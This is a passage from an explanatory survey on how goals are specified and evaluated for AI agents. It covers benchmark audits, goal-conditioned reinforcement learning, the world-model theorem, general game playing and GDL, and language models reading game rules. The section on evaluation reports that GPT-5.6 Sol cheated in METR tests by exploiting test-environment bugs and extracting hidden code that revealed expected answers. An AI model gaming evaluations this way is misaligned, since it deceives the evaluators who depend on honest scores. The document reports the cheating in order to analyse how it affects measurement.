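Agents also need to recognize when a question is unnecessary. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to estimate whether a question is worth asking. The agent asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of a mixture of vague and clear ones. Some other methods asked questions about as often but were much less accurate in deciding when to ask.

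### When the score depends on the reading

Evaluating an agent requires a rule for what counts as success. If the instruction is in English and the rule is a program, the two may specify different goals, and the score then partly measures how well they agree. Two evaluations from 2026 show how large this effect can be.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes to the code pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

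- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task asks for a diagram tool to make use of type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and required things that the description didn't ask for. One description reports that a mathematical function misses a root. The original programmer had fixed three faults in that function at once, and the tests check all three.
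- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If none of those could be solved from the description, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so it doesn't show how many of the other 362 are flawed.

Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's history. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the solutions or problem texts. A model can therefore learn the evaluator's goal from its training data, even when the instruction doesn't state it.

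OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. The flaws include strict tests, missing requirements, and tests that cover too little, so that incomplete solutions pass. The best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%, so by that estimate at least a tenth of the tasks were both broken and passed. OpenAI has an interest in such findings, because flawed tests can lower its models' scores. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

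The other case concerns cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

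| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same data. The first and last rows correspond to two goals that differ by one clause:

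$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{passed}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{exploit}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{passed}.$$

They differ in the same way as the errand with and without the kitchen ban. Leaving the attempts out implies that the goal doesn't determine whether they succeeded, and removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and thinks 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. It also thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change as a result.

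### Does accepting any sentence make a search maximally general?

If generality means the range of goals that a user can *state*, a process that accepts any English sentence is the most general, because English includes the formal languages, at least if users may put formulas in their sentences. But a process also has to solve most of the goals in its range, and "tidy the office" isn't a goal, in the sense of a set of successful trajectories, until someone or something chooses an interpretation.

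When a translator turns English into goals for a solver, the solver's goal language limits which goals can be expressed. In the four rooms, if the planner accepts only final states, the translator turns every English sentence into one of 16 sets of rooms or an error message. The errand becomes "be in the office" at best. English gives the owner many ways to state the same 16 goals but adds no new ones. A translator can add goals if it also rewrites the environment, as the translators for temporal goals do, but those goals come from the rewriting and not from English.

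An agent that reads and acts has no such limit. But its interface doesn't show which goals it can achieve, and testing it requires a rule for success. Evaluators of coding agents therefore choose tasks they can write tests for, and a high score is evidence about goals of that type. Many goals that can be stated in English have no clear test and remain unmeasured, and some may be the ones people most want to delegate.

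A fairer measure would count the distinct goals that a user can reliably get the process to pursue, and the questions and corrections this takes. A planner that accepts LTLf pursues exactly the formula it receives, whereas the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* would pursue the intended formula 27.8% of the time. That comparison favors the planner because it assumes that the user wrote the right formula. Cosler and colleagues describe writing formal specifications as error-prone and typically reserved for experts. By this measure, an expert might do better with a formula, and someone who has never seen LTL would do better with English and a few good clarifying questions.

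English goals can also carry over to new environments, an advantage that counting the goals in one environment doesn't measure. The formula "letter on shelf and newspaper in bin" is useless in a building with no letter. "Tidy the office" still applies there unchanged, because the listener works out what the words refer to. The listener has to do this again in every building, and the translators lost much of their accuracy at this step.

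## Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

A robot that works in the same building for years faces new goals but never a new floor plan. Its designers can therefore train a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes the current situation and a goal and returns the next action, instead of using a planner. For destinations in the four rooms, this policy is a table with 16 entries, one for each combination of current room and goal room. When the owner changes the goal, the robot looks up which door to take without searching for a route.

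For larger environments and richer goals, the table gets too big, so researchers train neural networks instead and test them on goals left out of training. An agent that achieves such a goal without further training does so *zero-shot*.

### Formulas as input

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains agents that receive an LTL formula along with each observation. Each training episode has a new formula, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for satisfying it and −1 for violating it. After each step, a program reduces the formula to what remains to be done, as the planner TLPlan did. The paper proves that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the whole history.

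Vaezipoor and colleagues also show why the agent should see the whole formula and not just the next sub-goal. In their example, two rooms each contain a blue square, one also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The goal is "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent that receives only "go to blue" can't tell which room it needs and succeeds half the time, while an agent that sees the whole formula can always succeed. They call the first type *myopic* and thought such agents might cope better with unseen formulas because they have less to learn, but their experiments, on sets of up to about $10^{39}$ different tasks, didn't support this.

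Their reward gives no useful signal for goals that no finite number of steps can confirm or rule out, such as "visit the office again and again". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles these goals with Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trajectory if it takes them through an accepting state infinitely often. A program lists the routes through the automaton to a loop with an accepting state, and turns each route into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid.

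For the errand, the sequence has two legs, first to the store and then to the office. TIDE passes these legs to its planner one at a time, but here the policy receives both together and can prepare for the second during the first. If several sequences would satisfy the formula, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value. For example, an agent asked to reach a green or a yellow zone without ever touching a blue one should head for whichever is safer to approach. The agent still does some search, but over the automaton rather than the environment.

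Jackermeier and Abate train the policy on such sequences rather than on formulas. In tests on discrete and continuous environments, it satisfied a wide range of finite- and infinite-horizon goals zero-shot, more often and more efficiently than earlier methods. Their training objective discounts every step, so the agent may accept a slightly lower chance of success to reach a goal sooner.

Both methods need a detector for every fact that a formula can mention. A robot with detectors for the four rooms can take on new errands, but it can't interpret "paper on the shelf" until somebody adds a detector for that and retrains it.

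### Any reward function

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, the agent first learns about its environment without any reward. Afterwards it must produce a good policy for whatever Markov reward the user supplies. The forward-backward method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, uses the fact that a policy's discounted total is a weighted sum of the rewards. Let $m_z(s,a,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $z$. The method trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, that output vectors of length $d$, so that

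$$m_z(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s').$$

Policy $z$ always takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. When the user supplies a reward $r(s')$ for each state, the agent computes $z=\sum_{s'}r(s')B(s')$. The discounted total reward for taking action $a$ and then following policy $z$ is $\sum_{s'}m_z(s,a,s')\,r(s')$. If the approximation is exact, this total equals $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Policy $z$ then takes the best action in every state, given that it follows $z$ afterwards, so it is optimal.

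The agent accepts every reward function as input, but the length $d$ limits how many it can tell apart. A reward for the four rooms is a list of four numbers. With $d=3$, some changes to that list leave $z$ the same, so the robot behaves exactly as before.

An agent trained on the four rooms can't do the errand, even with a large $d$, because the errand can't be written as a Markov reward over those rooms. A planner could instead search the 11 pairs of room and progress, but this agent would have to train on them first.

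### Goal depth and failure rate

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent must have learned a *world model* if it can achieve many goals in one environment. By this they mean an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for all $s$, $a$ and $s'$. The goals come from a small fragment of LTL.

- A *sub-goal* names a set of acceptable states and actions, and requires one of them now, at the next step, or eventually.
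- A *sequential goal* is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The length of the list is the *goal depth* $n$.
- A *composite goal* joins sequential goals with "or". Its depth is that of its longest list.

The goal "eventually the store, then eventually the office" has depth 2. Every composite goal that succeeds does so after finitely many steps, so the language can't express a permanent ban such as "never enter the kitchen".

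The agent may use its whole history, but its choices must be deterministic. It has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$ and every starting state,

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time and $\delta=0.2$, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The environment must be finite and fully visible, its probabilities must stay constant, and every state must be reachable from every other.

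Richens and colleagues prove that for $n>1$ the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\bigl|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that always matches the best policy ($\delta=0$), the bound on the error is $\sqrt{0.5/(n-1)}$. The error is therefore at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate ($\delta=0.9$) needs to maintain that rate up to depth 501 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

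### How the policy reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the office door sticks and opens with probability 0.7 on each try, and the robot has this goal, for some number $k$: "Go through the store door first, then try the office door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or go through the kitchen door first, then try the office door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times." The robot can't influence how often the office door opens, and its first move commits it to one half of the goal, so to do well it has to choose the more likely half.

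| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | kitchen door |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | kitchen door |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | store door |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | store door |

An observer who sees only the first moves finds that the robot switches at $k=7$, and estimates the probability as 7/10. Each try takes two sub-goals, one for trying the door from the hall and one for the outcome at the next step. The first move adds one more, so a goal with $N$ tries has depth $2N+1$. These questions use $N=10$, which gives depth 21.

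If the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the less likely half as long as that half is at least 50% as likely as the other. It can then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the number of openings $X$ and the switching point $k^*$ satisfy

$$P(X\le k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X\ge k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the door opens. The mean of $X$ is $Np$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that $X$ lies at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. The two conditions therefore imply that $k^*$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of $Np$. Dividing by $N$ and replacing $N$ with $(n-1)/2$ gives the bound.

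The bound is loose for good agents. If $\delta=0$, the switching point is the median of $X$, which is within 1 of $Np$, so the error is at most $1/N$. At depth 51, with 25 tries, the error is therefore at most 0.04, while the bound gives 0.1.

Each question is enormous when written as a list of sequences joined by "or", because the list includes every possible order of openings and failures. With 100 tries there are $2^{100}$ orders, more than $10^{30}$. Richens and colleagues therefore also give a method whose questions join just two sequences, such as "the door opens ten times in a row, or it fails $k$ times in a row". For the sticking door, ten openings in a row have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. A perfect robot switches from aiming for the failures to aiming for the openings at $k=3$, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for the chance that the door opens.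 This method has weaker error bounds.

### Goals that require no world model

A policy for one-step goals may give no information about any transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove this for goals that only require the next state to be in some set. Suppose two buttons in the hall ring a bell with the same probability. "Always press the left one" is optimal for the goal "the bell rings next" whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so knowing the policy doesn't narrow down the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model.

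Long goals can be just as uninformative. A robot could ignore its surroundings and run through all finite sequences of actions in order of length, without end. Since every state is reachable from every other, some sequence has a positive probability of hitting the target from every starting state. Infinitely many longer sequences begin with that one, so the robot reaches the target with probability 1. It then reaches each later target the same way, so it completes any list of "eventually" sub-goals, of any depth, with a failure rate of 0.

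The questions about the door work because they also contain "next" sub-goals, which the robot can permanently fail. If the door opens too often, the robot cannot correct the count by trying again. Deadlines would have a similar effect.

### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state, so their average probability was at least 0.2. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The table shows the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

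| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The estimates were still fairly accurate, because the agents did well on average. The maximum goal depth at which agents kept their average failure rate within 0.04 increased with experience, and the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, as in the theorem.

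Asking deeper questions helped little beyond depth 50, since the answers can't be more accurate than what the agent has learned. The agents in this test planned with an explicit world model, which the recovery method had no access to. The results therefore show that the method can extract a model the agent already has, but not that agents trained without an explicit model learn one.

### What the theorem leaves open

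For each transition, the proof uses only about as many questions as there are tries, so the agent doesn't need to handle the whole goal language. With a binary search over $k$, about 14,000 questions with 100 tries each would cover an environment with 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, as in the test. The bound doesn't depend on how many other goals the agent can accept.

Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks may, in principle, provide enough knowledge for any task in the same environment. An agent that knows the transition probabilities must still find a plan, which takes doubly exponential time for some LTLf goals. They also argue that adapting to a changed environment requires even more knowledge.

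The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches, or that it uses its world model for anything. A lookup table with the right answer to every question would contain the door's probability too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so their claim that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is about what a policy contains, not how it chooses actions.

Rare outcomes can go unlearned. Suppose a door opens on 0.5% of tries. The probability that it stays shut for all 100 of 100 tries is 61%, so even at depth 201, a perfect robot answers every question as it would for a locked door. This is a serious gap for an owner who worries about rare accidents.

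Richens and colleagues consider only fully visible environments, and it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts to be equally flexible.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent that does well on all goals up to a great depth may be too much to expect. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy without memory, which chooses actions from only the current state and the goal, falls short of the best on any goal, then for every $\delta$ below 1 there is some deeper goal on which it breaks the failure bound. The proof chains copies of the goal on which the policy falls short, with a return to the starting state between copies. A policy that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on one copy achieves at most $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of the best possible rate on seven.

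The calculation assumes that the agent pursues each copy of the goal as it would pursue the goal alone. A goal-conditioned policy may act differently, because the chained goal is a different input. Policies without memory can't complete even the errand. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem may use their history, so that limitation doesn't directly apply to them.

Compounding errors would still weaken the theorem, because deeper goals tighten its error bound only if the failure rate does not grow too quickly with depth. Suppose an agent loses 1% of the achievable success rate with each sub-goal, so that $1-\delta=0.99^n$. For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound falls to 0.12 at a depth of about 100 and then rises.

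Lu and colleagues therefore ask for good performance only on goals that test a single transition. Their questions offer exactly $r$ openings in $N$ tries against exactly $r+1$. A perfect agent chooses $r+1$ if the door's probability is above $(r+1)/(N+1)$. With ten tries and a probability of 0.7, it chooses 7 over 6 and 7 over 8, which places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11. If $\delta$ is below 0.5 and $p$ is the true probability, the error is at most

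$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For $\delta=0$ and 100 tries, the new bound is 0.005, a tenth of the older bound at the same depth of 201. The advantage disappears for less reliable agents. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.2$, the new bound is 0.092 and the old one 0.056, because the new one has a term that doesn't shrink with more tries. Exactly 50 openings in 100 tries is only 2% more likely than 51, so even a slightly unreliable agent can choose either.

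To certify a transition, Lu and colleagues compute the range of probabilities that fits the agent's answers and check whether the true probability lies inside it. The check requires the true probability, so an auditor needs a simulator or good measurements of the environment to find out which parts the agent has learned. Lu and colleagues also prove that behavior alone isn't enough, because for an agent that does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a wrong model of the environment in which the same behavior looks good.

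A maze with 625 states had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed the check. The agent took nearly optimal paths to the key and the door, but it behaved erratically on the way to the pen and paper and often got stuck in loops.

### Depth against number of goals

The size of a set of goals is a poor measure of what an agent needs to have learned. In the four rooms there are $4^{65}$, or about $1.4\times10^{39}$, lists of 65 destinations, about as many as there are tasks in Vaezipoor and colleagues' largest set. A robot can complete any of them with the table of 16 entries and a marker for its place in the list. These goals are deep as well as numerous, but the robot can reach every destination whatever it has done before.

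A hundred questions about the sticking door are harder for the robot. It has one chance to choose correctly on each, and its answers together determine the probability that the door sticks to within 0.05. The two rooms with locking doors are hard in a similar way at depth 2, because the robot can't return from the wrong room.

Goal depth is therefore a better measure than the number of goals, provided that the sub-goals can fail permanently. A useful test of a goal-conditioned agent would report its failure rate at each depth on goals with such sub-goals, including goals that depend on rare outcomes.

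## General game playing

In *general game playing*, a program receives the written rules of a game it has never seen and must play it almost at once, with no help from its programmers. The rules define what counts as winning, so each game gives the program both a new environment and a new goal, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives new goals in a single environment.

### A game written in logic

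Most research in the field has used the Game Description Language (GDL), in which a game is a logic program. A state is a list of the facts that are true in it, as in STRIPS. The four rooms make a small one-player game. The robot starts in the hall, makes three moves and wins if it ends in the office. In the listing, ":-" means "if", and capital letters are variables.

```
role(robot).
init(at(hall)).      init(step(0)).

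door(hall,store).    door(hall,kitchen).   door(hall,office).
door(store,hall).    door(kitchen,hall).   door(office,hall).
after(0,1).          after(1,2).           after(2,3).

legal(robot,go(Y)) :- true(at(X)), door(X,Y).
next(at(Y))        :- does(robot,go(Y)).
next(step(N))      :- true(step(M)), after(M,N).

terminal           :- true(step(3)).
goal(robot,100)    :- true(at(office)).
goal(robot,0)      :- not true(at(office)).
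```

Eight of these words are keywords with a fixed meaning. The rest, such as *door* and *at*, are the game designer's own.

- `role` names a player.
- `init` gives a fact that is true at the start.
- `true` refers to a fact in the current state.
- `legal` gives a move that a player may make now.
- `does` refers to the move a player has just chosen.
- `next` gives a fact of the following state.
- `terminal` is true when the game is over.
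- `goal` gives a player's payoff, a whole number from 0 to 100.

*Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) lists two more keywords, `base` and `input`, which the designer uses to declare every fact and every move, respectively, that can occur.

At the start, *at(hall)* and *step(0)* are true. The `legal` rule yields three moves, one for each door out of the hall. If the robot chooses the store, the program adds *does(robot,go(store))* and derives *at(store)* and *step(1)*, which become the new state. After the third move, *step(3)* is true, so the game ends and the `goal` rules give the payoff.

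STRIPS keeps every fact that an action doesn't delete, whereas GDL drops every fact that no `next` rule carries over. In games with several players, all players move at every step. To make them take turns, a designer gives each waiting player a single legal move that has no effect.

A description can follow GDL's syntax and still be useless as a game. In He and colleagues' example, the only player loses by going left and would win by going right, but no rule makes going right legal. Competitions therefore require *well-formed* games, in which every player always has a legal move, play always ends, and each player can reach a payoff of 100 if all the players cooperate. He and colleagues wrote a program that repairs faulty descriptions with as few rule changes as possible. Its users state the required properties in a small temporal logic with a "next" operator. They use this logic to check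 games, and players never receive goals in it.

GDL doesn't let `goal` depend on `does`, so the payoff can depend only on the facts in the final state, not on how play reached it. To make the errand the goal, the designer has to replace the two `goal` rules and add facts that record the robot's progress.

```
next(shopped) :- does(robot,go(store)).
next(shopped) :- true(shopped).
next(done)    :- does(robot,go(office)), true(shopped).
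next(done)    :- true(done).
next(spoiled) :- does(robot,go(kitchen)).
next(spoiled) :- true(spoiled).

goal(robot,100) :- true(done), not true(spoiled).
goal(robot,0)   :- not true(done).
goal(robot,0)   :- true(spoiled).
```

These facts serve the same purpose as the automaton that a planning translator adds to an environment, but a person writes them by hand. Of the nine possible plays, only the sequence store, hall, office now has a payoff of 100. Payoffs can also express preferences. If the robot could end the game with a "stop" move, the designer could assign 100 to stopping in the hall after finishing the errand and 70 to stopping anywhere else after finishing it.

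### From Metagame to Monte Carlo

Barney Pell proposed in the early 1990s that programs should compete at games their programmers had not seen. In his *Metagame*, a generator produced new chess-like games, and the programs had to play them from the rules alone. Pell wrote the generator and a player called Metagamer. Programmers still knew the games would be chess-like, so they could build general knowledge about such games into their players.

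GDL removed that restriction. Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) date the language to the first general game playing competition of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, in 2005. The competition offered a $10,000 prize, and its games included single-player mazes, chess variants, and games with both partners and opponents. Earlier game languages existed, notably Gala, but Schiffel and Thielscher note that Gala was only ever used as the front end of a program that computed optimal strategies.

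A central program, the game manager, runs each match. It sends every player the rules in GDL, the player's role and two time limits. In one sample match, players had 90 seconds to study the rules and 30 seconds for each move. At each step, the manager collects the moves, works out the new state and sends every player the others' moves. If a player's time runs out, the manager picks a legal move for it. The manager doesn't send the game's name, so players can't look up a strategy for the game.

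A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function that its programmers have tuned for chess. A general player needs such a function for games its programmers haven't seen. The first two winners derived one from the rules. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, identified quantities such as the number of pieces on the board and used sample games to find which ones correlated with a high payoff. Fluxplayer, the 2006 winner, estimated how close a position came to satisfying the `goal` rules, so two marks in a row in tic-tac-toe scored higher than one. Both are search processes that produce their own heuristics, as johnswentworth expects a general-purpose search to do.

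From 2007, the most successful players used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which needs no evaluation function. It builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps until the time runs out.

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of the formula below.
2. On leaving the tree, add the new position to it.
3. Play random legal moves until the game ends.
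4. Read off the payoff and update the average of every move on the path.

For a move $m$ that the search has tried $n_m$ times from a position it has visited $N$ times, with average payoff $\bar g_m$, the formula is

$$\bar g_m + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_m}}.$$

The second term favors moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly. Suppose that in the errand game the search has tried the store door 12 times with an average payoff of 33, and the other two doors nine times each with an average payoff of 0. With $C=40$, the store door scores $33+21=54$ and the others score 25 each, so the search tries the store door again. It has found the right first move without any knowledge of errands, because random play succeeds a third of the time after the store door and never after the other two.

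Random play gives little guidance when success is rare. In a nineteen-move version of the game in which only one of the 59,049 possible plays wins, almost every random game would score 0, so the average scores would not help in choosing moves. A designer can help by awarding 10 points for each of ten rooms visited in the right order. Two game descriptions with the same best plan can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

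CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the General Game Playing competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012 using Monte Carlo tree search. Sironi and Winands, in *Adaptive General Search Framework for Games and Beyond*, credit general game playing with much of the research on this method. They note that no single setting or combination of enhancements works best on every game, and that programmers still choose the algorithm and its options in advance. They propose a system that picks a search algorithm from a collection for each new problem and generates new ones if none does well.

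The competition ran until 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025). Its last winner, WoodStock, combined sampling with constraint solving. The results rank programs against one another, so they show which methods generalize best but not how a general player would do against a program built for the game being played.

### How much the language can describe

The original GDL covers only games without chance in which every player sees the whole state. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) introduces GDL-II, which adds two keywords to remove this limitation. A player called `random` chooses among its legal moves with equal probability, so a designer can model a door that opens on 70% of tries by giving `random` ten moves, seven of which open it. Rules for `sees` determine what each player learns after a step. In a card game, they would show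 each player only its own hand.

In 2011, Thielscher proved that GDL-II is universal, meaning it can describe every finite game that can be drawn as a tree of moves. For games without hidden information or chance, the designer simply writes one fact for each point in the tree, one legal move for each branch, and the payoffs at the ends. Thielscher and colleagues used the same construction to show that a much simplified form of GDL can express every finite game with perfect information.

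Such a description is as long as the game tree. The office game can be described in 18 facts and rules. A version with nineteen moves needs 34, because only the list of step numbers grows, but its tree has 59,049 endings. Universality shows that a description exists, but not that it is short, which a designer also needs.

Abdallah Saffidine proved in 2014 that GDL is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation. He turned a Turing machine into a one-player game in which each move carries out one step of the machine. This requires infinitely many possible states, which GDL can produce because terms can nest. For example, a rule that turns *tape(X)* into *tape(s(X))* makes the fact longer at every step, without limit. Therefore no program can tell for every description whether the game ever ends or whether anyone can win it. A program can answer both questions if the designer has to declare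 all possible facts in advance, since $k$ facts allow at most $2^k$ states.

Thielscher later extended the language again with GDL-III, in which rules can refer to what players know. The goal of a number-guessing game can then be to *know* the number. In GDL-II, the designer could only reward naming it correctly, which a player can also do by luck.

The main alternative to GDL is Ludii, which builds games from named concepts. In GDL, the designer of tic-tac-toe has to define rows, columns and both diagonals before stating that a line of three wins, whereas Ludii has a built-in "line" concept. *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025), which has language models generate game descriptions in Ludii, reports that Ludii can represent over 1,000 traditional board, card, dice and tile games. Ludii's developers have proved that their language is universal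 too.

In practice, the languages differ in speed. GDL has few keywords, which makes it easy to define and reason about, but *Regular Games* explains that deducing each move logically takes so much computation that large games become unplayable. Another alternative, Regular Boardgames, encodes the rules as a regular expression that matches the possible plays. A player that simulates fewer random games per second has less evidence for each move, so the choice of language can affect how well the same search process plays.

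### The payoff as a goal language

For a fixed set of final states, GDL's payoffs can express many goals. The office game can end in three rooms, and the designer can give each any integer payoff from 0 to 100, which allows $101^3$, or about a million, payoff functions. These include every Boolean goal about the final room and many graded preferences. If the state includes progress facts, the designer can also set any LTLf or LDLf goal. The goals that GDL can't express are those about infinite trajectories, since a well-formed game has to end, and rankings with more than 101 levels.

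Judging by that list, a general game player accepts a wider range of goals than most planners. But competitions don't test that range separately, because the board, the moves and the payoffs all change from one game to the next. When a player loses at an unfamiliar game, the loss doesn't show whether it failed to use the payoff rules or to cope with the moves.

Opponents make results still harder to interpret. In planning, a plan either achieves the goal or doesn't, whereas there may be no plan that guarantees a win at chess, and whether a player wins depends on the opponent. The requirement that every player can reach a score of 100 if the others cooperate excludes only goals that are impossible from the start.

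Organizers could isolate the goals by changing only a game's `goal` rules. If chess were played for the most remaining pawns, a Monte Carlo player would use the same program to read the new rules and average the new payoffs.

Learned players don't adapt like this. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but it trained a separate neural network for each game by playing against itself on thousands of specialized processors, for about nine hours in chess and 13 days in Go. Each network estimates the chance of winning under the usual rules, so, like a chess engine's endgame tables, it would be of little use for the pawn goal without retraining. Faster simulators such as *Ludax* (2025), a board-game description language that runs on graphics processors, can shorten the training but don't make it unnecessary.

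### Language models that read the rules

A large language model can take a GDL description as text and needs no training on the particular game, but it may not follow the rules correctly. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) reports how well four models followed the rules of 35 games. An exact GDL interpreter can compute every correct answer, so the models' outputs could be checked automatically. The table shows the average share of answers that were correct in every detail.

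| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List all legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Listing legal moves was hardest in games with large and highly conditional sets of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact list for only 15% of chess positions, although its lists overlapped heavily with the correct ones. Errors also accumulate over several moves. With 95.6% accuracy per step, five independent steps would all be correct about 80% of the time, but the model's success rate was 73.4%.

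Some of the models' mistakes came from using knowledge that was not in the game description. In a trading game called *farmers*, the designer had forgotten two rules, under which players lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow a different type. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. But during the tests, the models applied the missing rules and so produced wrong states. In some versions of checkers, the models kept the facts about white squares after the first move, although no `next` rule carries them over. A human reader would probably make both mistakes. Goals stated in English have a similar problem, because the listener fills gaps with what the speaker probably meant, but a formal game description leaves nothing to fill in.

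To test how much the models relied on familiar words, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the designers' vocabulary and repeated the five-move task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings as names, and to 52.3% with ordinary but unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest", perhaps because their usual meanings interfered. They call the loss mild, which is fair for the two Gemini models but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose rate fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with unrelated words.

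None of the four tasks uses the `goal` rules, so the results are about how well models understand an environment, not whether they can pursue a payoff in it. The models tested are no longer the strongest available. A model that makes an error in one state out of 20 could still play well if a GDL interpreter kept track of the state and the model only chose moves. This is similar to having a model translate a goal and a planner do the search.

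### Games that come without a goal

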